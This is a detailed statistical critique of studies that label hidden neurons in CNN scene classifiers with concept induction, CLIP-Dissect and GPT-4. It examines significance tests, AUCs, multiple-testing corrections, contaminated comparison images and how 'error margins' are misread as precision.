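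The researchers also examined images that don't fit the crosswalk label. The target images that don't activate the neuron are mostly computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K, and one shows mainly sky and a road sign. The non-target images that do activate it include results for "central_reservation" (the strip between the two directions of a highway), "road, car" and "fire_hydrant". The researchers suggest that other parts of the road may trigger the neuron. Several of these images also show plants, and 48% of the images from a search for "bushes, bush" activate it.

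### Nineteen of twenty labels pass

All of the 20 confirmed labels except "building" have a p-value below 0.05. The table includes AUCs converted from some of the z-scores in the same way as for the crosswalk neuron.

| Neuron and label | Target images | Active, target | Active, non-target | z-score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: shower_stall, cistern | 35 | 100% | 54% | −8.30 | 0.92 |
| 1: cross_walk | 47 | 91% | 29% | −8.92 | 0.89 |
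| 51: road, car | 21 | 100% | 48% | −6.03 | 0.89 |
| 22: skyscraper | 39 | 97% | 56% | −7.74 | 0.87 |
| 56: flusher, soap_dish | 53 | 92% | 64% | −6.47 | 0.77 |
| 36: tap, crapper | 23 | 91% | 71% | −3.59 | 0.72 |
| 49: footboard, chain | 32 | 84% | 66% | −2.58 | 0.63 |
| 18: slope | 35 | 91% | 69% | −2.03 | 0.60 |
| 0: building | 42 | 81% | 73% | −1.28 | 0.56 |

The median AUC of the 19 labels that pass is 0.82, so most of them describe a substantial difference, but their AUCs range from 0.60 to 0.92. Ranking the labels by z-score gives a different order from ranking them by AUC. "Flusher, soap_dish" has a more extreme z-score than "road, car" despite a much lower AUC, because it has 53 target images instead of 21.

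"Slope" passes and "building" fails, but the data don't show that "slope" is the better label. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.70 for the AUC of "slope" and 0.47 to 0.65 for "building". Dividing the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests would make "slope" and "footboard, chain" fail as well, leaving 17 that pass.

"Building" may have failed partly because of its comparison images. The non-target images for a label are those retrieved for all the other labels. Here, these include images for "skyscraper", which labels two neurons, and "edifice, skyscraper", which labels another. By the stated counts, these three neurons' labels supply 123 of the 671 non-target images. A neuron that responded perfectly to buildings would activate on nearly all of those 123 images, and this would count against its label in the test.

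### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

In the 2024 paper, Dalal and colleagues also labelled the same neurons with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI, and put those labels through the same two stages. They gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in each neuron's positive images and in one negative image per scene class. They asked it for three types of object or scene that represented the positive images but not the negative ones, and kept one of the three.

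| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a label | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Confirmed labels | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Significant, as published | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different significant labels, as published | 19 | 5 | 12 |

CLIP-Dissect has the highest share of significant results (8 of 8), GPT-4 has the most neurons with a significant label, and concept induction has the largest number of distinct labels. The researchers conclude that concept induction performs best, but these counts could support ranking any of the three methods first.

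CLIP-Dissect's perfect score is weak evidence that its labels are good, because the score covers only the 8 of its 48 labels that passed the confirmation stage. A method with one good label and 47 bad ones could get the same score. One of the 40 labels that failed was "restaurants" for the crosswalk neuron, which activated on 32% of restaurant images and 34% of other images.

The number of different labels is also a questionable measure. The researchers argue that repeated labels add no new insight, but neurons that respond to the same thing should have the same label. Concept induction labels five neurons "shower_stall, cistern", "lid, soap_dispenser", "tap, crapper", "flusher, soap_dish" and "shower_stall, screen_door". GPT-4 labels three of these neurons "Bathroom", one "Bathroom Interior" and one "Toilet Brush". Concept induction gets credit for five different labels and GPT-4 for three,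 although both mostly describe bathrooms. The more specific labels would be more informative if each neuron distinguished its own fixtures from the rest of the bathroom, but the test doesn't examine this separately.

The methods are also tested on different images. A label's target images depend on the label itself, and its non-target images depend on the same method's other labels. For "tap, crapper", 155 of the 690 non-target images come from searches for the four other bathroom labels, which makes the test harder for a neuron that responds to bathrooms in general. Under GPT-4's broad label "Bathroom", the neuron doesn't have to distinguish one set of bathroom fixtures from another. A fair comparison would test every proposed label on the same annotated images and report each label's AUC, including the labels rejected at the confirmation stage.

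In a second comparison, the researchers trained a classifier for each proposed concept to recognise it from the activations of all 64 neurons. The linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4. The researchers point out that the best 22 concepts from concept induction average 96.0%. But choosing the best 22 of 69 would raise any method's average, and the CLIP-Dissect average includes all 22 of its concepts.

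High accuracy in this comparison also doesn't support the label of any single neuron. The linear classifier for toasters is 97% accurate, so the layer as a whole carries information about toasters. But the neuron labelled "dishcloth, toaster" activates on only 16% of its target images, compared with 39% of the others, so its label is wrong.

### Several labels for one neuron

Concept induction returns a ranked list of labels for each neuron, and the preprint also tests the second and third. It confirms 14 second labels and 13 third labels, some of which repeat first labels, and all 27 passed the Mann–Whitney test. Counting the first labels, 46 of 47 passed.

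For some neurons, the labels agree. Neuron 3 passes with "night_table", "pillow", CLIP-Dissect's "dresser" and GPT-4's "Bedroom", so it probably responds to bedrooms or something typical of them. Other neurons pass with labels that disagree, such as neuron 18 with "slope", "field", "dining" and "Outdoor Scenery", neuron 54 with "skyscraper" and "hedgerow, hedge", and neuron 43 with "central_reservation" and "mountain".

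These results are compatible, since a neuron can respond more to both dining rooms and fields than to the average image in a comparison group. But either result alone would give a misleading idea of the neuron. A significant result for "dining" doesn't rule out an equally strong response to a hillside. Even the crosswalk neuron has a second label, "Street Scene", which came from GPT-4. Its z-score of −9.62 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86 after allowing for ties. That is close to the 0.89 for "cross_walk", but the images differ, so we can't tell from these AUCs which label is better.

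### Errors in the published tables

Most of the p-values for concept induction appear as "<.00001", including those for "tap, crapper" (z = −3.59) and "wardrobe, air_conditioning" (z = −4.00). The correct one-sided p-values for these two labels are about 0.00017 and 0.00003, so both still pass easily. Correcting for ties wouldn't bring either value below 0.00001.

One error changes GPT-4's total. Its label "Urban Street Scene" for neuron 31 has a z-score of −2.4 and a printed p-value of 0.164, so the researchers count it as a failure. The two-sided p-value for this z-score is 0.0164, so someone probably dropped a zero. GPT-4's total should then be 26 of 27, with only "Living Room" for neuron 14 failing.

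The counts of distinct labels are also wrong. The 20 confirmed labels from concept induction include "skyscraper" twice, so 19 are distinct, and 18 remain after "building" fails, but the papers report 19 significant labels. For GPT-4 they report 12, apparently by subtracting the two failures from 14 distinct confirmed labels. But the two labels that failed, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", both passed for other neurons, so all 14 remain. Concept induction therefore leads by 18 to 14, not 19 to 12.

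The z-scores and p-values of the different methods aren't directly comparable. The p-values are one-sided for concept induction and two-sided for GPT-4. The z-scores for GPT-4 seem to be corrected for ties, unlike those for concept induction. For example, GPT-4's label "Street Scene" for neuron 23 has a z-score of −10.83 with 42 target images, which would require an AUC of at least 0.98 without the correction. But 14% of the target images don't activate the neuron, and these can at best tie with non-target images, so the AUC can't exceed 0.91.

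Such details can matter a lot, as a second test of "cross_walk" in the preprint's appendix shows. The label is tested again because the program also returned it as the second label for neuron 1. The number of target images and the share that activate the neuron are the same as before, but the z-score is −11.94 instead of −8.92. It differs because the comparison images now come from the searches for the other second labels, and because the new score is corrected for ties. Without that correction, a z-score with 47 target images can't go beyond −11.87, even if every target image activates the neuron more than every comparison image. The correction alone would have changed the original −8.92 to about −10.7.

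### The researchers' own caveats

Dalal and colleagues call the 80% cut-offs "ad-hoc values" that they could have chosen differently. They tried other cut-offs for the positive and negative sets in an early exploratory analysis and found little difference. But they warn that this analysis wasn't fully rigorous, and they later realised that the network they had used was incompletely trained. Most of that network's neurons activated on either nearly all or nearly none of their target images, so changing the cut-offs could make little difference.

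The researchers also acknowledge that many non-target images activate the neurons. Ideally, they say, a neuron would activate on a high share of its label's target images and a very low share of the others. They give neuron 16, "mountain, bushes", as a good example because it activates on all its target images and 25% of the others. They write that its activation predicts mountains and bushes "with relatively high certainty". But there are only 27 target images and 686 others, so about 174 of the 201 images that activate the neuron came from searches for something else. Some of those, such as the results for "slope", may well show mountains too. Neuron 29, "lid, soap_dispenser", activates on 80% of non-target images, and the researchers consider its activation a much less reliable sign of its concept. The 2026 article adds error margins, which measure how often each neuron activates without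 its concept.

The researchers raise the possibility that some neurons don't respond to objects. They might instead respond to colours, contrast or the position of lines and round shapes, none of which appear in the object annotations that the program used. Concept induction can then only return an object that happens to occur with the feature, and a web search for that object will often return images with the same feature.

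## The repeat on SUN2012: comparison images, many tests and retraining

The crosswalk neuron and its neighbours all came from one trained network. Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different network design, InceptionV3, and a different collection of photographs, SUN2012. They used SUN2012's ten largest scene classes, which match those in the ADE20K study except that "snowy mountain" replaces "conference room". The network classified 93% of its validation images correctly. They again labelled the 64 neurons in a layer near the output.

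For each label they downloaded up to 100 images from Google and again held out 20% for the Mann–Whitney test. Of the 32 labels they confirmed, 29 passed the test. The strongest result was for another crosswalk neuron, which activates on 95% of its target images and 23% of the others. Its z-score of −6.74 corresponds to an AUC of 0.94.

The three labels that failed are "cars" for neuron 28, "plant" for neuron 40 and "field" for neuron 50. "Cars" and "field" each passed for another neuron, so the searches for them returned usable images, and they failed here because they don't suit neurons 28 and 50.

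SUN2012 produced 32 confirmed labels, compared with 20 for ADE20K, and 29 significant labels, compared with 19. The researchers mix the two measures by comparing the 32 confirmed labels from SUN2012 with the 19 significant ones from ADE20K. The photographs, the network design and the number of search images all changed at once, so it's impossible to say why SUN2012 produced more labels.

### Correcting for 32 tests

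A meaningless label has about a one in forty chance of passing this test. If all 32 labels were meaningless and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975³², or 56%. Two standard corrections with different aims deal with this problem.

The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of even one false pass to 0.05. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. This works because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Of the 29 significant labels, 26 meet the stricter threshold.

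The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of meaningless labels among those that pass. The researcher sorts the 32 p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th a limit of 0.05 × k/32. The researcher then finds the last p-value within its limit and passes its label and every label before it. The table shows the end of the list.

| Rank | Neuron and label | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
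|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23: fence | 0.00063 | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 27 | 21: bedroom, duvet | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.042 |
| 28 | 18: city | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.044 |
| 29 | 41: pole, handrail | 0.027 | 0.0016 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 40: plant | 0.13 | 0.0016 | 0.047 |
| 31 | 28: cars | 0.27 | 0.0016 | 0.048 |
| 32 | 50: field | 0.36 | 0.0016 | 0.050 |

"Pole, handrail" is the last label within its limit, so all 29 labels up to that rank pass. The limits rise with rank because a few false passes matter less when many labels pass. Even if all 32 labels were meaningless, only about 32 × 0.045 = 1.45 would have a p-value below 0.045, and 1.45 is 5% of 29. If only one label had a small p-value, its limit would be the same as under Bonferroni.

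The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another only in certain ways. These tests may not meet that condition, because the target images for one neuron serve as comparison images for the others. A more cautious version, valid under any dependence, divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32, or about 4.06. This version rejects the label "pole, handrail" and leaves 28 labels.

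Bonferroni is better for someone who plans to rely on one particular neuron. Benjamini–Hochberg loses fewer good labels, so it suits someone who wants to describe the whole layer and can tolerate a wrong label or two. The choice doesn't matter for most of the SUN2012 labels, since 19 of the 32 p-values are below 0.00001.

### What stays the same after retraining

Later in 2026, Sen Sarma and colleagues needed labelled neurons for a comparison of real and generated images, so they repeated the whole SUN2012 procedure, including the training. This time they confirmed 25 labels, and 24 of them passed the test.

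The same group had also repeated the ADE20K study. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler retrained the network on the original ten scene classes and trained other networks on different sets of classes. The table adds the number of labels that survive a Bonferroni correction within each network.

| Network | Confirmed | Significant | After Bonferroni |
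|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, original | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| ADE20K, retrained | 19 | 15 | 10 |
| ADE20K, ten other classes | 23 | 17 | 16 |
| ADE20K, 30 classes | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| ADE20K, 50 classes | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| SUN2012, original | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| SUN2012, retrained | 25 | 24 | 22 |

In every network, between 74% and 100% of the confirmed labels are significant. The number of confirmed labels varies much more, from 8 to 32 out of 64 neurons. In the retrained ADE20K network, a third of the significant labels would no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

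The labels of individual neurons, however, can change when the network is retrained. The order of the neurons in such a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights gives a network that behaves identically. If training starts from new random weights, neuron 22 in the new network has no more in common with the old neuron 22 than with any other neuron in the old network. In the ADE20K repeat, Akkamahadevi and colleagues note that the label of neuron 22 changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus". Neurons 8, 16 and 18 also have confirmed labels in both networks, and none kept its meaning. The label of neuron 16, for example, changed from "mountain, bushes" to "button panel and oven".

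The SUN2012 rerun doesn't fit this pattern. Nineteen neuron numbers have confirmed labels in both runs. Six have the same label in both, four have very similar labels (such as "cars" and "car"), and nine have different ones. Shuffling the second run's labels among the 19 neurons would produce only about one exact match on average.

The activations are also similar in the two runs, with a correlation of 0.89 for the share of non-target images that activate each neuron. Neuron 49, for example, changed its label from "ironing_board, shoe" to "shower_curtain", but its share barely moved, from 62.06% to 62.14%. Both trainings probably gave this layer the same random starting weights, as happens when a program fixes its random seed, though this is an inference from the published numbers. If it's right, the rerun is a less independent check than training from new random weights would have been,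 yet about half of the 19 labels still changed.

Neuron 48 went from "bidet" to "toilet", and neuron 62 from "air_conditioning, chest_of_drawers" to "wardrobe_and_telephone". Both may well respond to the same kind of room as before, with a different object now narrowly at the top of the program's list. The changes were larger for neuron 31, which went from "snowy_mountain" to "bidet", and neuron 58, which went from "snowy_mountain" to "desk". Anyone who uses a published label therefore has to use the network with the same trained weights or test the label again.

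### Snowy mountains among the non-target images

Six of the 32 confirmed neurons in the first SUN2012 run have the label "snowy_mountain". Unless the researchers removed images with shared labels from the comparison group, they tested each of these six neurons against pictures of its own concept.

The researchers don't seem to have removed the images from the other five "snowy_mountain" searches. The published percentages fit a total of 1,260 non-target images, which is 20 held-out images for each of the other 63 neurons. Removing the "snowy_mountain" images would leave 1,160, and no whole number out of 1,160 gives the 67.62% reported for neurons 31 and 36, whereas 852 out of 1,260 does.

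The non-target percentages almost certainly show how often each neuron activates on other labels' images, although Sen Sarma and colleagues define them in the text as how often other neurons activate on the label's own images. The text's definition would also give 1,260 combinations, from 63 other neurons and 20 images. But under that definition, the percentages for the six "snowy_mountain" neurons would be nearly equal, since they would describe almost the same set of neurons on the same kind of image, and they range from 40% to 68%.

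The group's other papers also support this reading. Akkamahadevi and colleagues write that non-target activations come from images for the labels of "all other neurons", though they also call these labels unrelated. *Automating CNN Neuron Interpretation using Concept Induction*, by Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, describes a program that downloads images separately for each neuron. Six searches for the same words probably return many of the same pictures, so some non-target images may be copies of target images. This is all still an inference, which the program code or the image lists could confirm or refute.

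The effect on the AUC is easy to calculate, because the AUC for a mixed comparison group is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts. Suppose a neuron has an AUC of 0.94 against images that really don't show snowy mountains. Against other pictures of snowy mountains its AUC is 0.5, since neither side should tend to be higher. With 100 such pictures among the 1,260, the measured AUC is

(1,160 × 0.94 + 100 × 0.5)/1,260 = 0.905.

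The z-scores of the six neurons correspond to AUCs between 0.83 and 0.93, with an average of 0.90, so without the contamination the average would be about 0.93. In the rerun only neurons 0, 19 and 36 have this label, and all three also had it the first time. Their AUCs rose from 0.90 to 0.93, from 0.93 to 0.97 and from 0.91 to 0.97, respectively. Less contamination would raise the AUCs, but retraining could also have improved the neurons.

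The ADE20K network with ten other scene classes is a more extreme case. Ten of its 17 significant labels are "Mountain", and the percentages are consistent with 1,100 non-target images per neuron. If those 1,100 include the 180 images for the other nine "Mountain" neurons, a neuron that separated mountains perfectly from everything else would have an expected AUC of only 0.92. The best of the ten has 0.92, and three others have 0.91 or 0.92. In the 30-class network, only one confirmed neuron is labelled simply "Mountain", and its AUC is 0.98.

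This kind of contamination makes good labels look worse but doesn't make bad ones pass. The effect grows with the number of neurons that share a label, so comparing AUCs between labels underrates the concepts that the network represents most often. Removing every comparison image whose search matches the tested label would fix most of the problem, but there would still be related labels to consider. Neuron 7's label, "snow, mountain", surely belongs with "snowy_mountain", but it's less obvious whether pictures found under "city" should count against "skyscraper".

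### Easy and hard comparison images

Even without the contaminating images, the comparison images may be too easy to tell apart from images that fit the label. In the SUN2012 study, the other labels include "toilet", "dishwasher", "bidet" and "skyscraper". A neuron that responds to snow, mountains, wide landscapes or just large pale areas under a blue sky could separate snowy mountains from most images with these labels. Harder comparison images share some of the label's features and lack others. The table shows what three hypothetical neurons would do.

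| The neuron responds to | AUC against bathrooms | AUC against snowy streets | AUC against mountains without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any snow | High | About 0.5 | High |
| Any mountain | High | High | About 0.5 |
| Only snowy mountains | High | High | High |

Comparisons with the two harder groups distinguish these neurons, but comparisons with bathrooms don't. The harder groups should be tested separately, because a few hard images have little influence on a pooled result. If the snow neuron has an AUC of 0.98 against bathrooms and 0.5 against snowy streets, its pooled AUC is 0.97 when snowy streets make up 2% of the comparison group and 0.74 when they make up half. The pooled AUC therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the neuron.

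*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) shows how much the source of the images can affect how often a neuron activates. The neuron labelled "building" activates on 43% of non-target images from Google but only 11% of those from ADE20K. The neuron labelled "buffet" activates less often on non-target images from Google (33%) than on those from ADE20K (40%).

For "cross_walk", which collection is the harder test even depends on how strong an activation has to be to count. Images from ADE20K are less likely than those from Google to activate the neuron at all (21% against 28%), but more than six times as likely to push it above 40% of its peak (9.8% against 1.5%). Perhaps ADE20K contains more street scenes that look like crosswalk scenes but have no crosswalk, while the Google images, which were found by searching for other neurons' labels, more often activate the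 neuron weakly.

A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to something other than its labeled concept can choose comparison images to test this. For the crosswalk neuron, these might be roads photographed from the same height, with lane markings and parked cars but no crosswalk. If the AUC stays high, lane markings and cars can't account for the response. If it drops to 0.5, the label "crosswalk" is too narrow, however small the original p-value was.

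### Twenty search results are fewer than twenty observations

The first results of a web search can include near-duplicates, such as cropped copies of one stock photograph, which the Mann–Whitney test treats as independent observations. Search engines also rank certain kinds of picture higher than others. The top results for "snowy mountain" might mostly show sharp peaks in sunshine, with few pictures taken in fog or from a ski lift. A neuron that responds to blue sky above white ground could then easily pass the test for that label.

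The standard correction for groups of similar observations is the design effect. If images come in clusters of m, and activations within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n images carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For exact copies in pairs, m is 2 and ρ is 1, so 20 images count as 10. For clusters of four similar pictures with a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 2.5 and 20 images count as 8. The formula was made for averages, but it works approximately here because the AUC is itself an average over the target images, which are by far the smaller group.

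The "snow, mountain" neuron has a z-score of 3.43 after correcting for ties. If its target images came in such clusters of four, the standard error would be about √2.5 = 1.6 times as large. The z-score would fall to 2.2 and the p-value would rise from 0.0006 to about 0.03, so the label would no longer pass the Bonferroni threshold. The cluster size and correlation are invented, and the real values could increase the standard error by more or less than this. A label with a z-score of 6 would pass with or without this clustering.

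Resampling by cluster avoids having to guess the correlation. The researcher groups images that belong together, for example with a program that measures how similar two pictures are. The bootstrap then draws whole clusters instead of single images, so all copies of a photograph enter or leave the sample together. For non-target images, the natural clusters are the searches they came from, with identical searches merged. The confidence interval will usually be wider than one that ignores clusters, and it becomes unreliable if there are only a few clusters.

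Wrong search results are a separate problem. If a tenth of the target images don't show the concept and activate the neuron no more than non-target images do, a true AUC of 0.94 drops to 0.90. Ambiguous words can cause larger errors. "Shell", the label of neuron 32, could bring up seashells or petrol stations, and "plant" could bring up a fern or a factory. In the rerun, neuron 9 is labelled "fence_and_central", perhaps short for "fence and central reservation". It's unclear what a picture of "central" would show, yet all 20 target images activate the neuron and the p-value is below 0.00001. The test confirmed that the neuron responds to whatever the search returned. To find out whether those images match the label, someone has to look at them or use images that people have already annotated.

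### When the concept is the unit

A claim that a neuron responds more to snowy mountains than to other things is about other things in general, but the pictures from the 63 other searches cover at most 63 of them. Downloading 1,000 more pictures of toilets would make the comparison with toilets more precise, but it wouldn't show how the neuron responds to glaciers or clouds.

Psychologists have the same problem. An experiment might show hundreds of participants the same ten photographs of faces and draw a conclusion about faces in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny argued in 2012 that the usual analyses treat the chosen stimuli as the only ones of interest, and so produce too many false positives when researchers generalise beyond them. They proposed a statistical model that treats both the participants and the stimuli as random samples, so that the uncertainty depends on the number of stimuli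 as well as the number of participants.

For neuron labels, a simple version is to average the activations for each concept and rank the concepts by their averages. If the label has no special connection to the neuron, the labelled concept is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The first SUN2012 run has at most 59 different labels, because six neurons share a label, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/59, or 0.017. That is much larger than the reported "below 0.00001" and wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests. Lowering this minimum requires more concepts, because it doesn't depend on the number of images per concept.

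The ranking is useful even without a p-value. A label can have a high AUC against the pooled images and still rank fifth because four other concepts activate the neuron more strongly. Those four concepts contribute only about 80 of the 1,260 images in the pooled test, so they hardly affect its result.

The same reasoning applies to claims about the labelling method. The SUN2012 study tested 32 labels with 1,280 images each, but it counts as only one network when judging whether concept induction works in image networks in general. Its labels aren't separate confirmations either, since six of the 29 that passed are "snowy_mountain" and were probably tested on overlapping sets of pictures. The relevant sample for the general claim is the seven networks in the table above. One research group trained all seven on scene photographs, and two of them probably started from the same weights.

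## Error margins: how often the neuron fires without the concept

The label "central_reservation" for neuron 43 in the ADE20K classifier passed its significance test easily, although the neuron activates on 85% of its non-target images. The test doesn't measure how likely a new photograph that activates the neuron is to show a central reservation.

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler argue that researchers had mostly measured how often a neuron responds to its concept and had neglected how often it responds to anything else. The second rate matters, and a p-value alone doesn't show it. In the later SUN2012 study, Sen Sarma and colleagues report both percentages next to every p-value.

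### False alarms at four thresholds

The false-alarm rate, which the researchers call the "error margin", is the share of non-target images that activate a neuron above some threshold. The hit rate is the share of target images that do so. The researchers took the three best labels for each neuron and calculated false-alarm rates on Google images at four thresholds: 0, 20, 40 and 60% of the neuron's highest recorded activation. They kept the labels with a hit rate above 80% at the lowest threshold.

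| Label and neuron | Hit rate above 0 | False alarms above 0 | above 20% | above 40% | above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| central_reservation (43) | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| building (0) | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| buffet (62) | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| cross_walk (1) | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| open_fireplace and coffee_table (41) | 88.5% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

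Most false alarms are weak activations, so a higher threshold removes nearly all of them, even for "central_reservation". But it also removes target images, and the researchers give hit rates only for the lowest threshold.

The earlier test gives a rough estimate of this loss for the crosswalk neuron. The median activation on the held-out crosswalk images was 4.13, below the 40% threshold of 4.36. At that threshold, the neuron has a false-alarm rate of only 1.5%, but it misses more than half of those images.

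### Requiring several neurons at once

The researchers expect a network to spread information about a concept over several neurons, so a group might detect the concept better than any single neuron. They could not test all 2⁶⁴ possible groups of the 64 neurons, so they only combined neurons with related labels. A group counts as active if all its neurons are above the threshold. The largest group is for "skyscraper".

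| Neurons | Hit rate above 0 | False alarms above 0 | False alarms above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Adding a neuron to a group can't raise its hit rate or its false alarm rate on the same images. The group becomes a better detector if false alarms fall proportionally more than hits, as they do here. A skyscraper image is 1.8 times as likely as another image to activate neuron 22, 3.3 times as likely to activate the group of three, and 6.2 times as likely to activate the group of four.

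The improvement would be larger if the neurons' errors were independent. Multiplying the false-alarm rates of neurons 22, 54 and 63 gives 0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516 = 20%, but the measured rate for all three together is 29%. Some images evidently activate all three without showing a skyscraper, perhaps because they show streets or other large buildings.

The hit rates of single neurons and groups aren't strictly comparable. Neuron 22's rate of 99.4% fits 155 out of 156 images, while the 80.6% rate for the group of four fits 739 out of 917, so the researchers probably used a larger pool of images for the groups. Part of the drop between the two rates could come from the different images.

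It's also unclear whether a group of neurons is better than one neuron with a higher threshold. Raising the threshold for neuron 22 to 20% of its peak lowers its false-alarm rate from 54.9% to 21.9%. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that both detectors have the same false-alarm rate, then compare their hit rates, but the published tables don't contain the hit rates needed.

### Why "wrong in at most 12.4% of cases" doesn't follow

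The researchers use neuron 62, the "buffet" neuron, to explain the error margin. They correctly state that about 12.4% of non-buffet images activate it above 20% of its peak. They then conclude that if a new image activates the neuron this strongly, the network has detected a buffet, and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. Dalal and colleagues repeat this reading in their 2026 article.

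The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron. The chance that a detection is wrong is the share of activating images that don't contain a buffet, which equals one minus the precision. To get from one to the other, we need to know how common buffets are.

Suppose 1% of images show a buffet. Out of 10,000 images, 100 show one and 9,900 don't. The hit rate at the 20% threshold isn't published, but it can't exceed the 83.6% at the lowest threshold, so at most 84 of the 100 buffet images activate the neuron. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 images (12.4%) also activate it. So at most 84 of about 1,309 detections, or about 6%, are correct.

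The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of images that show the concept, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f).

The numerator is the share of all images that show the concept and activate the neuron. The denominator adds the share that activate it without showing the concept. For the buffet neuron, the ratio is 0.00836/(0.00836 + 0.1225) = 0.064.

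The next table shows the precision for other thresholds and values of b. All the values use the 83.6% hit rate, so those for the three higher thresholds are upper limits.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Precision if 1% show a buffet | if 10% do | if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| 20% of peak | 12.4% | 6% | 43% | 87% |
| 40% of peak | 3.7% | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 60% of peak | 0.8% | 51% | 92% | 99% |

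For the researchers' reading to be correct at the 20% threshold, at least 51% of images would have to show a buffet. A collection of catering photographs might meet that condition, but ordinary photographs would not. Groups of neurons have the same problem. If 1% of images show a skyscraper, precision is about 2% for neuron 22 alone and about 6% when all four skyscraper neurons must be active.

This mistake can mislead people who use the labels. Dalal and colleagues' demonstration program, ConceptLens, lists the concepts it detects in an uploaded picture with their error margins, and they explain that a lower percentage indicates higher confidence. A margin of 12.4% for "buffet" can go with a precision of 6% or 87%, depending on the pictures that people upload, but a user who sees that margin will naturally think the program is probably right.

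### Checking the margins on annotated photographs

To check whether the false-alarm rates from Google images also hold for other images, the researchers measured them again on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K photographs. The existing object annotations were too incomplete for this, so crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose from a list every concept that applied to each photograph. The photographs were split into 35 batches of 30, and five workers labelled each batch.

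The hypothesis was that false-alarm rates would be similar or lower on ADE20K, but 43 of the 132 rates compared (33 concepts at four thresholds) rose. At the 20% threshold, "buffet" rose from 12.4% to 25.8% and "cross_walk" from 6.8% to 16.4%. Some other rates fell a lot. "Building and dome" fell from 45.1% to 5.9% at the 20% threshold, and the group of four skyscraper neurons fell from 13.1% to 3.0% at the lowest threshold.

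The word "buffet" may be part of the problem, since it can mean a meal or a piece of furniture. The program's first choice for neuron 62 was "sideboard", another name for the furniture, but only 21% of the images found by searching for that word activated the neuron. GPT-4 labelled the same neuron "Dining Room", which passed its test. If the neuron responds to dining rooms in general, its activations on ADE20K photographs of dining rooms without a buffet would all count as false alarms.

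The ADE20K figures also set an upper limit on precision, without any assumption about how common buffets are. The percentages for "buffet" fit 887 photographs without a buffet, of which 229 activate the neuron above the 20% threshold. At most 163 of the 1,050 photographs can then show a buffet. Even if all 163 activated the neuron, only 163 of 392 detections (42%) would be correct, so a "buffet" detection on these photographs is wrong at least 58% of the time.

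Dalal and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 article that neuron 62 behaves differently on the two collections. They argue that such differences strengthen their findings because the method still produces statistically significant results. But the margin for "buffet" was too low by half on new pictures, and falling rates for other concepts don't help someone who relies on that margin for this neuron.

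### Significant falls that were rises

For each of the 132 comparisons, the researchers ran a Mann–Whitney test of whether the false-alarm rate was higher on Google images than on ADE20K. They report 13 significant results at the lowest threshold, then 15, 21 and 23 at the higher ones. The number of rates that fell decreases as the threshold increases, from 28 out of 33 at each of the two lower thresholds to 18 at 40% and 15 at 60%. Of the 72 significant results, 21 are for rates that rose.

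Some of the p-values can't belong to the printed rates. At the 60% threshold, the false-alarm rate of the skyscraper group is zero on Google images and 0.12% on ADE20K, which fits one photograph out of 864. The printed p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶, but a difference of one photograph is not evidence that the rates differ. The rate for "road" fell from 44.6% to 8.5% at the lowest threshold, yet the list of significant results omits it. The researchers may have compared the sizes of activations instead of the shares above the threshold, but they don't describe doing so.

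### Testing the selected results again

The researchers then tested the 72 significant results again, all together, by applying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between the Google and ADE20K rates. The p-value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, which they present as further evidence that the margins hold.

This second test is circular. It uses only results that the researchers kept because a first test on the same images had indicated a fall. The problem is clearest at the lowest threshold, where all 13 selected rates fell. When all 13 differences have the same sign, the one-sided p-value of the signed-rank test is 0.5^13, or 0.00012, which is the published value. Selecting 13 rates that fell would produce the same p-value even if rates were as likely to rise as to fall.

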